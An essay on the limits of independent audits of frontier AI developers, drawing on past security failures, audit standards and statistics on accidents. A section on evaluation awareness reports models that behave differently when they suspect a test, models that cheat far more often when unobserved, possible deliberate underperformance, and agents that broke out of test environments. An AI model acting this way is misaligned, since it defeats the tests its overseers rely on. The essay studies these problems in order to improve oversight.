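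The CIA had certified and accredited the network, which met all the agency's security requirements at the time. But those requirements did not include monitoring users' activity on specialised networks like this one, although the CIA had such safeguards on its main network. Users shared administrators' passwords and could access old files indefinitely, and the network had no effective controls on removable disks. Most of the hacking tools were not kept separate, so someone who needed one could access many.

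An auditor comparing the network with the rules would have passed it, because the main fault was in the rules, which let the teams that ran specialised networks decide how far to police themselves. No single officer had the power to make sure that every system was secure. Regular reviews of staff with special access covered the main network but not people with similar access elsewhere. Anthropic's security drive in 2026 similarly missed the evaluations its partners ran.

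The investigators admitted that if the employee had given the data to a hostile state, "we might still be unaware of the loss". They thought the same was true of most of the data on the agency's specialised systems.

### Microsoft's old key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary. They had obtained one of the signing keys that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that a user has logged in, which let them forge that confirmation. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

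The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents, described several ordinary failures behind the attack in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft had created the key in 2016, and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, and stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old. The key used in the attack should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw meant that it also gave access to the email of businesses and governments.

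The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using an alarm its own staff had written to spot unusual access to mailboxes. The alarm relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. The alarm had gone off falsely before, but staff investigated anyway.

The US government approves cloud services for its agencies through a programme called FedRAMP, which relies partly on outside assessors. Its checks may have missed the problem because the key belonged to a consumer login system, and someone assessing a service for government agencies would have had little reason to ask how old that system's keys were. The board recommended updating FedRAMP and holding special reviews after serious incidents.

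The board also compared Microsoft with other large cloud companies and found that they had security controls Microsoft lacked. Such a comparison could have revealed the gaps before the attack, even without a rule requiring those controls. An auditor who works with several AI developers could compare their controls in the same way.

Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft of the key, but nine months after discovering the intrusion it still didn't know how or when the key was stolen. It had published a probable cause in September 2023 and soon realised the statement was inaccurate, but it didn't correct it until the following March, after repeated questions from the board.

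### The drains at Pirbright

Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses face a problem similar to containing an AI system, because they have to work with something that must not get out. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle and other livestock, broke out on a farm near Pirbright in southern England. The strain was not thought to be circulating in nature, but two organisations on the Pirbright site were using it: the Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded laboratory, and Merial, a vaccine manufacturer.

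*Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) concluded that the virus had almost certainly come from the site, most likely through leaking drains. Merial was growing the virus in 6,000-litre batches and disinfected its waste before releasing it, but some live virus probably survived. The waste then ran through old pipes to a second treatment plant that both organisations shared. The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth* reported that tree roots had pierced the pipes and that some manholes were badly sealed. After heavy rain, builders' vehicles may have carried contaminated soil towards the farm.

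Officials licensed the site after inspecting the laboratory and closely examining its documents, according to the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report*. The inspectors from Defra, the government's environment and farming department, knew that live virus might enter the drains, so they counted the pipes as part of the site's containment. But nobody appears to have inspected the pipes regularly and thoroughly. The air filters and other main safety features inside the laboratories had no serious defects.

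Responsibility for the drains was divided, and although Merial's site director accepted that live virus was probably entering them, the institute's safety officer apparently did not know. The director was also Merial's lead safety officer, so one person had both commercial and safety duties. Two government bodies inspected Merial, and Spratt recommended that one of them take responsibility for checking all of its containment.

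Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) says safety investigators found that Merial had complied with its duty to treat waste before sending it on. The system as a whole still failed, because the pipes between that treatment and the next leaked. Two AI companies that share a test environment could similarly miss a fault between their parts if each audits only its own.

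Better inspection might not have been enough. The institute, Merial and Defra had discussed replacing the pipes for years, but nobody provided the money. Defra issued the licences and carried out inspections, but it also paid for about 65% of the institute's work at Pirbright. A strict finding by its inspectors could therefore have disrupted research Defra needed and left Defra with part of the repair bill. The government later moved inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, a separate regulator.

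A second leak occurred that November, even after the investigations. A later review by Iain Anderson, quoted in the Irish Times' *UK FMD blamed on 'shabby' facilities* (2008), blamed the continuing problems partly on poor communication at the site.

Nobody proved how the virus escaped. Although it had a distinctive genetic sequence, investigators couldn't say for certain which organisation it came from. Copies of a stolen file are often identical, so a leak of model weights could be harder to trace unless the developer had marked each copy.

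### Which threats does the evidence cover?

The evidence that security measures reduce breaches is strongest for common criminal attacks. These attacks are frequent enough to count, and victims usually notice them because criminals often lock files or demand money. Several insurers have found that policyholders who harden their systems and install updates promptly tend to make fewer claims, as expected, since both measures remove weaknesses that attackers exploit.

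There is reasonable evidence that standards and audits reduce careless mistakes, but it rests on fewer studies, mainly Kwon and Johnson's finding that accidental breaches eventually fell. Reducing the attack surface should also catch some mistakes, such as Anthropic leaving unpublished files open in March 2026.

Closing network connections does little to stop an employee who has a valid password. Insurance data are also a poor guide to spying, because customers can claim only for losses they notice, and a spy can copy a file without disrupting the business. In one study of Google accounts, a second login step that used the owner's device stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted attacks. It may be even less effective against a state.

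Vault 7 and the Microsoft intrusion offer some evidence of what works against insiders and states. The CIA kept the finished versions of its hacking tools in a better-protected folder of several terabytes, which made them harder to copy. Its investigators had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never got them. In the Microsoft intrusion, the State Department detected a skilled state group because it had a detailed log and staff who investigated an ambiguous alarm. These are only two cases, but an auditor can test for both protections without knowing who the attacker will be.

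## Can auditors do at AI developers what they do elsewhere?

Auditors can check how an AI developer runs its computers and makes decisions much as they check a bank or a refinery. Judging an AI model is harder because auditors lack tested standards, the models change several times a year, and some models may behave better when their inputs look like a test. It could also take decades to tell from accident counts whether the audits work.

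### What would auditors check against?

A steam boiler inspector can look up how thick the steel should be. Engineers have revised such rules for over a century, often after explosions. AI auditors have no comparable rules for how well a test environment must contain a model, or for which test results should stop a release. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit.

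ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a structured way of governing AI systems, but it doesn't prescribe any particular technical measures, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding ISO 42001*. An auditor could use it to show that nobody was responsible for the test environments, but not to decide how well sealed they should be. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a first standard, AEF-1. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a much more detailed one, although staff at his think tank on AI auditing helped to write it.

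The gap is smaller for security. Auditors can already compare a developer with RAND's lists of specific measures, such as limits on how many people may copy the weights. Established rules can also be wrong, as when the CIA lost its hacking tools from a network that met every requirement. And auditors don't need a standard to see that a supposedly sealed test environment is connected to the internet. The lack of standards therefore doesn't justify putting off checks on who can copy a model's weights, although it is a good reason to distrust a verdict that the model is safe to release.

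### Can audits keep up?

An ISO 42001 certificate runs for three years, with smaller reviews in between. A developer that releases a major model about every 110 days will release roughly ten in that time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

A test environment can become unsafe even if nobody changes it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that developers can strengthen their test environments, but their agents will be much more capable six months later. Boiler inspectors don't have this problem, because they can assume that steam will behave the same way next year.

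Some auditors already offer more frequent checks. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a service from the American accountants' professional body and the AI insurer AIUC that combines an ordinary security examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. If a developer released models at random times between these tests, a new model would first be tested about six weeks after release, on average. That's far sooner than a year, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only days.

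The delay matters more for short-lived faults. Suppose auditors visit once a year at a random time and notice every fault that exists that day. They would have a 50% chance of catching a fault that lasts six months, but only a 2% chance of catching one that lasts a week. A yearly audit is better suited to faults like the open connection in Anthropic's tests, which went unnoticed for months, or a weak rule about who may stop a test, which could last for years.

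### Who is qualified, and who decides?

Nobody seems to have counted the people qualified to audit a frontier developer. NovelVista, a training company, cites an unofficial estimate that about 350 organisations had ISO 42001 certificates by mid-2026, but that figure counts auditors' customers rather than auditors. BSI, the British standards body, reports a shortage of qualified auditors even though hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance. Many of these services come from AI developers, which raises doubts about their independence. BSI sells certification, so it benefits if customers believe that good auditors are rare.

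Accreditation bodies check the certifiers themselves. *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*, from the American accreditation body ANAB, lists the requirements for certifying companies under that standard. Among other things, certifiers must meet a standard that ISO (2025) published specifically for AI certifiers, which covers their competence and rigour. By March 2026, the American, British and Dutch bodies had accredited BSI (2026).

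This system gives customers a reason to trust that a certifier can assess how a company manages AI, but not that it can tell whether a model can break out of a test environment, so "accredited AI auditor" may mean much less than a reader would expect. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate accreditation programme for frontier AI, with several grades and specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, similar to the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. A draft federal bill that DLA Piper (2026) describes would have the government license auditors.

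Desai runs Schellman, an accredited audit firm, and she objects that the White House accord doesn't define who may assess the developers, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She is right that the accord leaves these points undefined, though Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who qualifies. The companies' deadline for hiring an auditor is less than four weeks away.

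Illinois law is a little stricter because it requires auditors to show competence. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* describes the question in its title as still unanswered. METR is an obvious candidate, but it said in an early post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything. METR is growing quickly, though. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to fund risk assessments and incident investigations.

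Audits may not require many people. If each of the six companies in the accord needed a team of ten, 60 auditors would be enough. But developers want to hire the same people. Kahn reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that few people know both the technology and its governance, and that those who do often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Brundage proposes building mixed teams from accounting firms, security testers, AI safety organisations and universities.

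Even a well-staffed team may have too much to read. The three investigators at OpenAI faced 70,000 messages and files from the agents, or about 3,900 per person per day. They used AI to help, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation".

### Models that suspect a test

Auditors in other industries rarely have to worry that a machine will notice they are testing it. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of how well people can still monitor AI agents. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of test runs that it might be in an evaluation. The runs were alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*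 that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, or may behave the same way regardless. Anthropic's own measure comes closer to capturing the effect on behaviour. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.

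A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, a task it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). The result is tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work on one deliberately tempting task. If it held more widely, an auditor whose tests were as easy to recognise would underestimate cheating by a factor of about five.

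Models may also answer differently depending on who is asking. Krywko describes a study by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer AI developers' employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models don't, so an auditor can't easily tell when a user's identity is affecting the answers.

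All this mainly undermines good results in tests of behaviour. A bad result is still informative, because a model that breaks into a computer when it suspects a test probably wouldn't behave better if it thought it was unobserved. Poor scores on dangerous abilities are less reassuring, since a model might underperform on purpose. AISI has tried ten ways of detecting this.

Evidence about the company is much less affected. Whatever a model suspects, auditors can read access records, measure how long staff took to handle an alert, and check whether the board saw bad news. But they need logs that AI agents cannot edit. People also behave better under observation, as the lower death rates in American hospitals during inspection weeks suggest. Auditors can partly avoid this problem by reading records from before they arrived.

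Chiodo similarly recommends sampling what models do when they don't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples of ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal calculations, where they could look for signs that a model suspects it is being watched but doesn't write that down. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it has an interest in better access, but developers already use these methods on their own models.

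### Why accident counts can't settle the question soon

Suppose every developer has the same chance, p, of a catastrophe each year, and that n developer-years pass without one. The probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Researchers could reasonably rule out any p that makes this probability less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

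If six developers went five years without a catastrophe, those 30 developer-years would only rule out rates above roughly 10% per developer per year. A 10% rate, which hardly anyone would call safe, would mean a 47% chance that at least one of the six had a catastrophe in any given year (1 − 0.9⁶).

| Record without a catastrophe | Developer-years | Highest yearly rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
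| 6 developers for 5 years | 30 | 10% |
| 12 developers for 10 years | 120 | 2.5% |
| 12 developers for 25 years | 300 | 1% |
| 12 developers for 250 years | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that audits had lowered the rate would be harder still. Suppose the rate is 2% a year without audits and 1% with them. The chance of a clean record over 30 developer-years would be 55% without audits and 74% with them. A clean record would therefore be very weak evidence that audits had halved the risk, because it would be only about 1.4 times as likely if they had.

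Even one catastrophe in 30 developer-years would leave the yearly rate very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 17%. The real uncertainty is greater, because developers share suppliers and training methods, so their risks aren't independent. More capable models may also change the risk every year.

### What could researchers measure instead?

Near misses happen often enough to compare their number from year to year. If a developer recorded 20 one year and 10 the next, chance alone would produce a fall that large only about 5% of the time. But better monitoring raises the count, as it does for breaches, so the seriousness of near misses may matter more than their number. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude 5.1 models rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low", because the break-ins during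 Anthropic's tests had made the company less certain.

**Planted faults** avoid the counting problem, because the people who plant them know how many there are. The audit committee, or whoever accredits the auditors, could plant harmless faults at the developer, such as a former employee's account that still opens a dummy weights file, or a test machine that can reach one harmless outside server. The auditors would then search without knowing where the faults were.

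Suppose auditors find 14 of 20 planted faults, along with 35 real ones. If they found 70% of the real faults too, there are probably about 50 (35 ÷ 0.7), 15 of them still undiscovered. With only 20 planted faults, this estimate is rough, and the true total could easily be from 40 to 77. The estimate also assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. Even so, the public would learn more from a detection rate than from a statement that the auditors found no significant problems.

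Measuring the **time from alert to response** would have revealed a weakness at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. After an alert on 27 June 2026, responders did not stop the runs. On 19 July, they began stopping them about five and a half hours after an alert. A company can measure this time in an unannounced drill. The record should include whether the response was right, because dismissing an alert is the quickest way to deal with it.

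**The share of findings repaired** addresses the failure at Texas City, where BP's auditors found the problems but managers did too little to fix them. After an incident in its own tests in August 2026, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had made all three changes. This is a good public record of repairs, but it is AISI's own account, so an auditor would want to test the changes. Serious findings should also be counted separately, because otherwise a company could repair 95% of its findings by fixing the easy ones.

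| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Which controls fail, and how badly | Better monitoring raises the count |
| Planted faults found | How much the auditors miss | Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones |
| Time from alert to response | Whether warnings reach someone who can act | Staff may dismiss alerts quickly to improve the figure |
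| Findings repaired | Whether managers act on audits | Easy repairs can hide a serious one left undone |

Nobody has shown that any of these measures predicts a catastrophe at an AI developer. Given BP's experience with injury rates, researchers should prefer measures closely tied to the ways a developer could lose control of its models. Planted faults and drills look the most useful, because a company can't improve its results simply by recording fewer problems.

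### Could audits mislead the public?

An audit could leave people worse informed than no audit would. Suppose a developer chooses an auditor, agrees a narrow scope and gets an accurate, favourable report, but its customers hear only that the company has passed an independent audit. Desai warns that they may take this as an endorsement of the whole system, and a politician could take it as a reason not to regulate. The developer might also train riskier models than it otherwise would. Audits have given this kind of false comfort in other industries that, unlike AI, had established auditing standards.

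The terms of some current reviews support this worry. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

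Letting companies veto reviews can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. Suppose outsiders write ten accurate reviews, five of them unfavourable, and the companies block three of those five. The public then sees five favourable reviews and two unfavourable ones, and gets too good an impression of the industry.

Anthropic has since promised better terms. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier developers. At Anthropic they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. The company could redact sensitive information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that working alongside staff would be "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also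 expects auditors to find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends.

The people trying to build the profession accept much of this. Brundage worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make money. He proposes an oversight body that could fine bad auditors or bar them from the work. Brundage and colleagues also point out that without audits, the public has to rely on what companies choose to disclose. Brundage's think tank takes money from an AI insurer and from current and former employees of frontier developers, though no donor provides most of its funding.

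Most of the audits this reply describes don't exist yet. If a company announces only that it has hired an auditor, the critics' warning will apply in full, because readers won't know what the auditor is allowed to see. METR's review is much harder to misread, because it discloses the veto and the thin evidence at the top.
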